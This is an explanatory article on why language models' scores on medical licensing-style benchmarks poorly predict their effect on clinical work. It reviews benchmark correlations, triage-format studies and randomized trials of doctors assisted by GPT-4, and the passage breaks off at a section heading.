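# Why Medical Exam Scores of Language Models Poorly Predict Their Effect on Clinical Work

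## What medical exams test and what counts as an effect on care

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. Doctors must pass written exams before they can practise, and thousands of exam questions are public, with their answers, so researchers had an easy way to test these programs on medicine. The best general models now correctly answer about 97% of questions in the style of the US licensing exam, which a person passes with about 60%. Yet in a randomized trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, doctors who could consult OpenAI's GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on written cases than doctors who could not, a difference that could be due to chance.

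Both results can be true. The exam score is the share of questions a program answers correctly when someone gives it the whole case. The trial result is a difference between two groups of people, and the people decide what to ask the program and what to do with its answer.

### What a MedQA question looks like

Most exam scores for language models come from knowledge benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The most common is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan for *What Disease does this Patient Have?* *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models and found that 60% relied on public exam-based benchmarks, most often MedQA.

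The English part of MedQA holds 12,723 questions from real and mock versions of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a three-step exam that state medical boards use to decide who may practise. Jin and colleagues set 1,273 of them aside for testing. Some ask for a single fact. Others describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis, the next test or the best treatment, with four options to choose from. An invented example:

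> A 61-year-old man with long-standing high blood pressure comes to the emergency department 40 minutes after a sudden, tearing pain began in his chest and moved to his back. His blood pressure is 178/96 mmHg in the right arm and 142/84 mmHg in the left. An electrocardiogram is normal. A chest X-ray shows widening around the great vessels above the heart. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
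>
> (A) Heart attack
> (B) Aortic dissection
> (C) Blood clot in the lung
> (D) Collapsed lung

The answer is B, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Working this out requires knowing that such a tear can cut blood flow to one arm, and connecting that fact with the pain and the X-ray.

The exam question gives the blood pressure in both arms. In a real emergency department, a doctor who has not already thought of a dissection will probably measure only one arm and miss the most telling number in the case. The exam question begins after someone has talked to the patient, examined him, ordered the tests and discarded the irrelevant details. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), which proposes a much broader set of tests, also criticizes exam questions for leaving out the work of finding the relevant details in a patient's record. It reports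 that only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real records.

### From the first passes to 97%

Guessing among four options gives an average score of 25%. The best method that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 got 36.7% on the English questions. By 2022 Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, had reached 60.2%, just over the 60% pass mark. According to figures collected in *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), GPT-4 got 86.1% in 2023 and Google's Med-PaLM 2 got 86.5%, compared with 87% for human experts.

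After that, scores had little room to rise. Vals AI, a company that tests models, stopped running the benchmark on new releases. The final ranking in its *MedQA* (2026) has o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, in first place with 96.52%, and the next two models, both newer, are within 0.2 points of it. The highest score, 97.4%, is from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a study by researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reported in eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

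Products that doctors use score lower than a general-purpose model. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the NYU work, reported 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate Expert AI, two assistants made for clinicians, compared with 96.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5. About two-thirds of US physicians still use OpenEvidence, according to eMarketer.

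It seems unlikely that the models' scores come mostly from memorising the test, although it has been on the internet since 2020. Nananukul and Kejriwal checked for memorisation by showing models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed roughly a quarter of the questions, which is hard to do by luck, and models scored on average 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct. But for every model, the largest group consisted of questions it answered correctly and could not reconstruct. The check is loose, because a model may have seen a question that it fails to reconstruct.

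### What HealthBench added

In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, which uses conversations about health instead of exam questions and grades replies against a list of criteria instead of a single right answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar Chinese benchmark, HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, largely generated by models, and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Each criterion carries points, which can be negative, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). If the man with the tearing chest pain wrote to a chatbot from home, one criterion might give points for telling him to call an ambulance at once, and another might take points away for suggesting an antacid.

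A second model, GPT-4.1, marks the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's marks agree with doctors' marks about as much as doctors agree with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That is a reasonable standard, but it means the marks are as debatable as doctors' opinions.

HealthBench was at first much harder for language models than MedQA. OpenAI reports scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for the later o3, and GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% in the NYU study. HealthBench scores vary considerably with the choice of conversations and criteria, so the three figures are better evidence that scores rose than of how much they rose.

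HealthBench tests some skills that MedQA leaves out, such as asking for missing information and recognising an emergency, but no clinician works with the model during the test. The MedHELM paper objects that HealthBench's criteria reward exhaustive, cautious replies, which suit a public advice line better than a colleague's quick question, and that the model acts on its own throughout. A HealthBench conversation may contain several turns, but the model writes only the last reply, which is marked without anyone acting on it.

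### The model alone, the assisted doctor and the effect

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model works through a set of simulated cases (written or role-played patients used in place of real ones) and its answers earn 90% of the marks. This is the performance of the model alone. Doctors then go through the same cases with the model open beside them and write down their own final answers, which earn 76%. This is assisted performance. Comparable doctors in the control arm work without the model but keep their ordinary resources, textbooks and web search included, and they earn 74%. The effect of giving doctors the model is the difference between the two groups of doctors:

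76% − 74% = 2 percentage points.

The model's own score of 90% is not part of this subtraction. If the model had scored 80% or 99% and the doctors using it had still scored 76%, the effect would still be 2 points. But if the doctors in the control arm had scored only 50%, the same assisted score would mean an effect of 26 points. A correct answer from the model adds nothing for a doctor who already knew it, and the model's exam score does not measure what the doctor already knew.

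The 16-point difference between the model alone and the control arm measures what one would gain on these cases by letting the model answer in the doctors' place, not what one gains by giving doctors access to it. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) makes a similar comparison. Physicians wrote replies to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and other physicians rated these replies below those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model behind free ChatGPT. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show how well the physicians who wrote replies would have done with the model's help.

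The quantities do not always fall in the same order as in the invented example. The Decoder reports that in HealthBench's early tests, which used models from September 2024, doctors who edited a model's reply scored higher than the model alone, and doctors who wrote without help scored lowest. By April 2025, newer models' unedited replies were scoring higher than the physicians'.

To measure an effect, a trial needs two comparable groups. Randomization provides them by randomly assigning each doctor, patient, or clinic to a group, so that apart from the model the groups differ only by chance. Without it, keen or skilled doctors might choose to use the model more often, and their skill would look like the model's effect.

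Chance can still affect the result, and researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of effects that fits the data. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that if researchers repeated a study many times in the same way, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. If the 2 points above came with an interval from −3 to 7, the trial would be compatible with both a slightly harmful model and a fairly useful one, and would not show that the effect is zero.

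An effect on care can be measured in the process of care or in patient outcomes. Process measures cover how clinicians gave or recorded care, such as whether they ordered the scan that shows a dissection or how well they wrote the note. A patient outcome is what happened to the patient, such as recovery, treatment failure or death. Better process may improve outcomes, but not always, for instance if the scan comes too late. Outcomes are also harder to study, because deaths are rare in most groups of patients and a trial needs very many patients to detect a change in them.

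### What an exam score means in a doctor

Exams leave out much of a doctor's work, but they are still trusted for licensing because doctors' scores correlate with their patients' outcomes. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) matched the scores of 2,525 foreign-trained doctors on Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, part of the USMLE, with 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure. After adjustment for severity of illness and for characteristics of the doctor and the hospital, each extra point on the exam was associated with a 0.2% lower death rate. Twenty points, roughly one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average), was associated with a 4% lower rate.

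A follow-up, announced by the exam programme in USMLE's *New Study* (2023), covered nearly 200,000 hospital stays for five common conditions and found fewer deaths and shorter stays among the patients of higher-scoring doctors. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same data to separate differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. It reports an odds ratio for death of 0.94 per standard deviation of exam score, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.99. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, and 1 means no difference. About 27 in 1,000 of these patients died, and an odds ratio of 0.94 would lower that to about 25.

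Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied a different exam, which certifies specialists in internal medicine. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays of patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme that mainly serves older people. Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter (confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). Because 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, this is about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Within thirty days, patients of the top-scoring doctors were only 3.5% less likely to die, and scores were not associated with readmissions.

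These differences are modest, and there are reasons for caution. Some of the researchers behind both the Abulela and the Gray studies work for the bodies that run the exams. None of the studies is randomized, so high scorers may differ from low scorers in diligence or in other ways that statistical adjustment misses. However, Abulela and colleagues point out that people who failed the exam never treat patients and so are missing from the data, which probably makes the link look weaker than it is. The association has appeared with two different exams and several groups of doctors, and it is probably real.

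Gray and colleagues found that doctors' exam scores predicted patient deaths. They found no link between any of the outcomes and the ratings that supervisors give doctors at the end of residency, the years of hospital training after medical school. These results could be taken to suggest that knowledge is what matters, and that a model with enough knowledge to outscore every doctor might save even more patients.

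The problem with this inference is that all 6,898 doctors in the study had finished residency. They had spent years taking histories, examining people, noticing when someone looked worse than their chart, and being corrected by seniors when they got it wrong. The study compares more knowledge with less among people who all have these skills, so it can't show what knowledge does without them. The supervisors' ratings are also informative. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that ratings of professionalism and communication were associated with what patients later reported about their doctors.

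A doctor's licensing score can stand in for skills the exam never tests, because doctors must also complete clinical training before they can practise. Alaa and colleagues compare the score to the SAT, the US college admission test, which is also a proxy for how a student will do, and they see "no compelling reason" to assume that medical exams serve the same purpose for models. A model can acquire the knowledge without clinical training, so its score does not guarantee that it has the skills such training teaches.

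A model that can pick the right answer from a list may still be unable to produce it without the list. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models questions from MedQA and two similar benchmarks with the answer options removed, so the models had to come up with the answer themselves, as a doctor must with a patient. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of this drop may be unfair to the models, since a question that asks "which of the following" can have several defensible answers without the list. Without human scores on the same questions, we also cannot tell how much a doctor's accuracy would fall. But the drops varied between models, and the largest, 40.0 and 37.6 points, were for the two versions of MedGemma, a Google model specialised for medicine. The bigger version scores 92% on MedQA with the options included.

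## Checking whether exam scores track performance on clinical tasks

Medical exams leave out most of clinical work, but a hospital could still use exam scores to choose between models if models that score higher also tend to do better on clinical tasks. Researchers can check this without involving users by giving many models both kinds of test, scoring the answers directly, and seeing whether the two sets of scores correlate.

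### Exam scores and clinical scores across 85 models

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, used published results to compare how language models rank on clinical tasks with how they rank on MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions. They searched for studies from January 2023 to January 2025 that had tested at least three language models on a clinical task, and included 168, with 702 evaluations of 85 models on 195 tasks. The rank correlation between MedQA and the clinical tasks was 0.59.

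A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.59 means the model with the higher exam score also does better on the clinical task in about 7 out of 10 pairs of models.

MedQA scores had a correlation of 0.59 with clinical performance, the highest of the 15 benchmarks that Kim and Yoon tried. But the correlation was 0.54 for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren, and 0.52 for HumanEval, a programming test. Neither tests medical knowledge, so much of MedQA's correlation is probably due to newer and larger models being better at almost everything. MedQA scores also correlated more strongly with other benchmark scores than with clinical performance, averaging 0.81 with other medical question sets and 0.87 with general benchmarks.

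The correlation varies a lot between kinds of task:

| Kind of clinical task | Rank correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients' questions | 0.52 | 7 |
| Managing a patient overall | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 13 |

Rows with few tasks are imprecise, but the overall pattern makes sense. Exam questions test the choice of a diagnosis or treatment, using information the question writer has already extracted. A low correlation means that the exam is a poor way to find out which model does a task best, not that models are bad at the task. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, models got their best scores on a test of extracting facts from clinical notes.

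The correlation of 0.59 may be too high an estimate for real care, because many of the "clinical" evaluations resemble exams. Two-thirds of them used multiple-choice questions, and 39% took their material from board exams or quizzes. The correlation with MedQA was 0.76 for evaluations based on board exams and 0.54 for those based on written patient cases.

The correlation of 0.59 may also be too low. Kim and Yoon accepted evaluations with as few as 20 cases, where luck can easily change the order of two similar models. They also estimated 42% of the medical benchmark scores statistically because they could not find published ones. Both kinds of error tend to weaken a correlation. It's hard to know which problem is bigger, but for work that doesn't resemble an exam, the lower half of the table is probably the better guide.

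### Why exam scores barely separate the best models

Kim and Yoon's 85 models range from small open models to GPT-4o, and their data predate most reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Someone choosing a model today will compare a few that all score in the high nineties. Because of what statisticians call range restriction, the correlation is lower within such a narrow group, even if the link between exam and clinical performance hasn't changed.

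To see how much lower, put exam scores and clinical scores on scales where each has a standard deviation of 1, and let r be the correlation between them. A model's clinical score is then the sum of two parts. Its exam score predicts the first part, which has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of r². The remainder has a variance of 1 − r². Now keep only the leading models, and suppose that their exam scores are u times as spread out as those of all models. The variance of the predicted part shrinks to r²u². The remainder doesn't shrink, because it is unrelated to the exam score. The new correlation is the standard deviation of the predicted part divided by the standard deviation of the whole clinical score:

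r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the leading models' scores are a quarter as spread out, u is 0.25, and with r = 0.59 this gives:

r′ = (0.59 × 0.25) / √(1 − 0.348 + 0.022) = 0.148 / 0.821 ≈ 0.18

If exam scores and clinical task performance have a correlation of 0.18, the model with the higher exam score of any two will do better on the clinical task about 56 times out of 100, only slightly more than the 50 expected by chance.

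This estimate is rough because the quarter is an assumption and the formula is meant for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. It also assumes that strong models differ from each other in the remainder as much as weak ones do. If leading models have become more alike in clinical skill too, the correlation will fall less. But luck in the exam itself lowers the correlation further. A MedQA score of 97% has a margin of error of about 1 point, which is larger than the gaps between the leaders in Vals AI's final ranking.

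In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 319 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines. The worst model got 311 right and the best got 318. The models' ranking on these questions had correlations of −0.18 and −0.40 with their rankings on two harder sets of clinical cases. Zhao and colleagues rightly call these correlations uninformative, since luck could easily account for a difference of seven questions. The negative values are therefore not good evidence that models with a better knowledge of guidelines are worse at using them.

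Large differences in exam scores can still carry over to other tests. In the NYU Langone study, OpenEvidence and UpToDate trailed the general models on exam questions and also came last on HealthBench, with 62.6% and 61.3%, according to eMarketer. But Gemini, which had the best exam score, got 79.3% on HealthBench, well behind GPT's 88.0%. So it seems that an exam score is good enough to rule out a weak model but is nearly useless for choosing among the best ones.

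Medical knowledge still matters, but the leading models all have a great deal of it, so it can't explain much of the difference between them.

### How far scores fall on harder tasks

A correlation only reflects the order of the models. All of them could lose 50 points on clinical tasks and stay in the same order, so how well they do on those tasks also matters. Paul Hager and colleagues did an early test of this in 2024. They gave models real hospital records and found that the models had trouble following guidelines and interpreting laboratory results. Those models were derived from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so the results are not a guide to current models.

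*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, with 87 tasks built from real clinical text in nine languages. Most of the text comes from patient records and case reports, and the rest from online consultations. Unlike exam questions, doctors' notes are full of abbreviations and non-standard expressions. The tasks are also more varied than exam questions, and include summarising a note, picking out every symptom in it and assigning the standard codes that hospitals use for billing.

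The researchers tested 95 models on clinical tasks. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 92 on US licensing questions in another study, scored 44.2 out of 100. The best score without worked examples was 44.8, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports DeepSeek-R1's 92 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 44.8 as scores from the same model, and concludes that even the strongest model handled fewer than half of the clinical tasks.

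That conclusion rests on a misreading of BRIDGE's overall score, which averages several different measures. For tasks like sorting notes into categories, BRIDGE uses the share of correct answers. For picking out symptoms or diseases, it uses F1, which combines how many items the model missed with how many it wrongly included. For summaries and answers to questions, it uses ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a model's text shares with a reference text. A doctor who wrote a good summary in different words would also get a low ROUGE score.

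The best scores by type of task were 87.6 for judging whether one statement follows from another and 70.9 for sorting texts into categories, but only 34.7 for summaries and 18.4 for answering questions. The last two scores could be low mostly because of wording. The best score for assigning standard codes was 9.9, which looks like a real weakness because a code is either right or wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging different measures can introduce inconsistencies, and they have no scores from clinicians on the same tasks. The difference between 92 and 44 therefore doesn't measure how much ability a model loses when it moves from the exam to real records.

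Some of the shortfall also came from models not knowing what the task required. When the researchers added five worked examples to the instructions, 91 of the 95 models improved. DeepSeek-R1 rose to 51.4, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 55.5. A hospital that sets up a model for one job can supply such examples, so its results would probably be closer to these higher scores.

BRIDGE also gives a reason to distrust high exam scores in models specialised for medicine. Most of these did worse than general models of the same family. A medical version of the small Llama 3.1 model, for instance, scored 20.2, while the general version scored 29.0. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of the medical models were trained too heavily on medical question sets. This would raise a model's exam score without improving it at much else.

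#### Leaving the clinical problem unstated

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark has three levels, which make it easier to see what a harder task adds. At the first level, the model answers a multiple-choice question about what a guideline recommends. At the second, it reads a short patient description that contains everything it needs to answer an explicit question. At the third, it gets a complete laboratory report with limited background and no statement of the clinical problem. It has to work out, for example, that it can use the results of a patient with fatty liver disease to calculate the risk of liver scarring. These reports also include normal and irrelevant results, and the prompts are about seven times as long as those at the second level.

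Physicians wrote the criteria for each answer, and an automated grader awarded the points. The ten models earned 97.5% to 99.7% of the points at the first level, 29.2% to 65.8% at the second and 18.2% to 44.7% at the third. On the laboratory reports, they earned an average of 77% of the points for noticing the relevant findings, 39% for calculating further values from the results and 16% for recommending what to do next.

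The lowest scores, which averaged 16.5% for matching the findings to evidence, were partly due to the grading. To earn these points, models had to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompt only asked them to interpret the case. A model could reach the right conclusion and still lose the points. Longer answers also scored higher, by about 6 points per 1,000 characters. The models avoided about 95% of the possible penalties for serious errors that the physicians had listed, such as misusing a threshold or altering a reported value. No physicians took the test, so we don't know how many of the points a good doctor would earn.

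The top-ranked model also depended on the level. OpenEvidence came seventh on the short descriptions and first on the laboratory reports, although it had done badly on HealthBench in the NYU study. Zhao and colleagues used OpenEvidence through its website and the other models mostly through programming interfaces, so the comparison may not be fair.

#### Testing other parts of the job

Much hospital work, such as writing notes and assigning billing codes, falls outside diagnosis and treatment. MedHELM asked 29 clinicians to review a list of medical tasks, expanded it to 121 tasks in five categories, and gathered 37 benchmarks to cover them. It then tested nine models, the newest from early 2025. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.76 to 0.89 on communicating with patients and 0.74 to 0.85 on writing notes, but only 0.63 to 0.77 on decision support and 0.53 to 0.63 on administration.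 They did particularly badly at medical calculations, writing database queries and, as in BRIDGE, assigning billing codes.

The note-writing and communication scores come from a jury of three language models. On a sample of answers, the jury agreed only modestly with clinicians (0.47, where 1 is perfect), but clinicians agreed with each other no better (0.43). The category scores suggest that one exam score can't stand for all five categories. They don't show that a model is ready to write notes but not to advise on diagnoses, because benchmarks can differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the work.

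*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reviews 39 medical benchmarks to measure the gap between knowledge and practice. It reports that leading models score 84% to 90% on tests of knowledge and 45% to 69% on tests of practice. These scores come from separate studies with different models, tasks and scoring methods, and the review did not pool them. The review counts HealthBench as a test of practice and gives a score of 60%, but the best HealthBench score in the NYU study is 88.0%, which is within the review's range for knowledge tests. The 88.0% score is weak evidence that the gap has closed, and the review's older scores are equally weak evidence of its size.

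Subtracting one score from another makes sense when researchers use the same measure for both and change how the model receives the case. The review cites research in which models diagnosed 82% of cases correctly from a written description, and 62.7% when they had to get the information by talking with a patient. Both figures are shares of correct diagnoses, so the 19.3-point difference is meaningful. It is much smaller than the headline drop in BRIDGE.

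### When the format of a test causes the failure

An artificial test can also make a model look worse than it is. One example is the dispute over ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI released in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its triage, meaning how well it judges the urgency of a case, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

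The researchers wrote 30 cases in two versions each, one with measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results and one without. Each version had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender, added a statement that could bias the judgement, or mentioned an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 replies. In every prompt, the researchers told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to pick one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now), even if it would normally ask a question. Three physicians had used guidelines to decide the right answers.

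ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, choosing a less urgent option than D. This result made the news, but it rests on 33 errors in 64 replies about two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and aortic dissection. All 128 of ChatGPT Health's replies about these conditions were correct. It also sent patients to a doctor in 65% of replies about cases that they could have monitored at home.

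The chatbot's stated confidence would not have helped anyone spot the errors, because it averaged 79% when the answer was right and 76% when it was wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found a similar problem with psychiatric cases: the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time.

The same reviewer objected that real users don't force a chatbot to choose a letter, and suggested letting it answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the letters because they make replies easy to compare, but listed the forced choice among the study's limitations. They argued that ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better in real use, because real patients' messages are less complete and less organised than the study's cases.

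Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They first wrote 17 cases and gave them to five leading models. The models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time under the exam-style rules and 70.1% of the time when they replied freely to messages in a patient's style. The difference was much larger for one asthma case, where three of the five models each recommended emergency care in at most 6 of 25 runs when they had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when they could write freely. An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation rescues triage.

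The researchers then repeated the test with Ramaswamy and colleagues' own 60 case descriptions and six models, and withdrew that conclusion. This time they varied the wording of the message and the form of the reply separately. A physician checked that the rewritten messages kept the facts and urgency of the originals, and two language models converted the free-text replies into answer letters.

| Wording of the message | Form of the reply | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
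|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| In a patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| In a patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free-text replies now did slightly worse overall, and much worse on the emergencies. But the 50.0% is misleading because all of these replies counted as C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", although they typically advised getting seen the same day, which has no letter on the scale. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical reply told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if these were high or if they couldn't check. When the same models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D every time.

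Requiring a letter answer therefore produced failures in the first experiment and removed them in the second. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also had a physician review 23 of the free-text replies, and the physician judged 20 of them safe. The sample was small and the only reviewer was also an author, so this is weak evidence that the advice was good. It does show that a doctor can find a reply acceptable that the benchmark counts as a dangerous error.

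The reply doesn't clear ChatGPT Health, because its experiments were done on other models, without access to the product. ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues' records. One failure also persisted in every answer format. ChatGPT Health gave an answer less urgent than D in 15 of its 16 responses to the asthma case without measurements, and the six other models did so in most of their responses in each format. Either all these models underestimate this kind of asthma attack, or D is not the only reasonable answer. The physician who checked the responses leaned towards the second explanation, but the guidelines that Ramaswamy and colleagues cite support D.

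The original study shows that ChatGPT Health can recognise an emergency with classic symptoms and still underrate one that is developing. The figure of 51.6% shouldn't be quoted as the share of emergencies the product misses, because it comes from only two conditions, and the rate for other models on the same cases varied between 17% and 50% when only the format changed. The 16 variants of each case add little evidence because, as the reviewer pointed out, most of the changes hardly affected the answers.

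Neither study tested triage as a conversation. Of the models' free-text replies to rewritten messages, 37% contained at least one direct question to the patient, and 60% gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report. The test ended before any patient could answer.

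## Testing doctors with and without a model on simulated cases

The tests described so far score a model's own answers. Trials that measure what doctors gain from a model usually start with simulated cases, because every doctor can then see the same patient, experts can agree beforehand on what a good answer contains, and no patient is harmed if the model is wrong.

### How such a trial runs

Later trials followed the pattern of *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 50 US doctors by email from three academic medical centres, in California, Massachusetts and Virginia. About half were residents, and most practised internal medicine. Residents received $100 and fully trained doctors up to $200. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of the doctors to use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Every doctor had an hour to work through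 up to six cases while a coordinator watched in person or over video.

The cases describe real patients and come from a set of 105 that an earlier study had used to test diagnostic software. Nobody has released them publicly, so GPT-4 can't have memorised them, as it might have memorised questions from MedQA. Four doctors on the team picked the six, leaving out extremely rare diseases and cases with few plausible diagnoses. They also removed giveaways, for example by replacing the term "livedo reticularis", which would have pointed a doctor to a short list of diseases, with a description of a purple, red, lacy rash.

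Each case gives the patient's history, the examination and the laboratory results. The doctor lists three possible diagnoses, with the findings for and against each, and then names the most likely one and up to three next steps. A perfect answer earns 19 points:

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 6 |
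| The most likely diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

Twelve of the 19 points are for setting out evidence. A doctor who recognises the disease at once but writes little about the alternatives can score lower than one whose diagnosis is only partly right but carefully argued.

Two doctors graded each answer separately and discussed it if their scores differed by more than 10%. They didn't know who had used GPT-4. This matters because they often had to decide whether a finding was "partially" or "completely" correct, and a grader who expects the model to help may score its users more generously.

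Both groups could consult their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate, but the control group could not use language models. The trial therefore measures what GPT-4 adds to a search engine and a reference work. If the control group had had nothing to consult, the measured effect would also have included the benefit of facts that doctors could have quickly looked up without the model.

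### The first result and what it rules out

The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and between cases, the effect was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The researchers also gave each case to GPT-4 alone three times and mixed its answers in with the doctors' for grading. Its median score was 92%, and its adjusted lead over the doctors without GPT-4 was 16 points (2 to 30).

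*Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the interval excludes a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one. The result is often retold less accurately, as proof that GPT-4 doesn't help doctors diagnose. Goh and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so it could easily have missed one of 4 or 5. The evidence on whether doctors reached the right diagnosis is even less certain. The odds of a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, but the interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent slightly less time on each case, but that difference could also be due to chance.

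The doctors didn't simply ignore the model, since all 22 surviving chat transcripts show them using it (three others were lost). Goh and colleagues suspected that the doctors wrote poor prompts, since the researchers had needed several attempts to refine the prompt they used to test GPT-4 on its own. Doctors might also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. As *Augmentation or erosion* points out, the trial tested none of these explanations. Doctors who already used language models more than once a month gained more (5 points, against −0.5 for the rest), but the intervals are so wide that we can conclude almost nothing from this.

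### GPT-4 and decisions about treatment

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a second trial by the same group published in 2025, tested management, or deciding what to do about a patient's problem. These decisions often have no single right answer. For example, if a scan happens to show a 2-centimetre lump in the lung, a patient who is unlikely to come back may need a biopsy at once, while repeated scans may be better for someone who doesn't have long to live.

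One trial randomly assigned 92 doctors to use either GPT-4 plus conventional resources or conventional resources alone. Each doctor worked through five simulated cases that revealed information in stages. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and doctors without it scored 35.7%. After adjustment, the difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it.

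Some of the 6.5-point gain may come from doctors writing longer answers. Longer answers scored higher, and graders didn't deduct points for wrong statements, so an extra suggestion could raise a score but not lower it. Adjusting for answer length reduced the effect to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). This adjustment may remove some of the real benefit, because a model can help by reminding a doctor of something worth writing down. The researchers also rated how much harm each answer could do, and found potential for severe harm in 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it. The benefit is therefore probably real, but somewhat smaller than 6.5 points.

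The two trials may well have measured a similar, modest effect, which was distinguishable from zero only in the larger trial. Their results therefore don't establish that GPT-4 helps with management but not with diagnosis. Within the management trial, doctors with GPT-4 gained the most on the diagnostic questions, 12.1 points (3.1 to 21.0). That trial's overall effect of 6.5 points also lies inside the diagnostic trial's interval of −4 to 8. Both trials started in the same winter and used the same model, an ordinary chat window and doctors who had little or no training in its use.

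*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 clinicians worked on 302 published cases, listing up to ten possible diagnoses for each. The list included the right diagnosis in 51.7% of cases when they used AMIE, Google's experimental medical model, and 44.4% when they used ordinary search tools. This gain of about 7 points is on a lenient measure, because a diagnosis in tenth place may not change what a doctor does.

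### A larger effect in kidney disease

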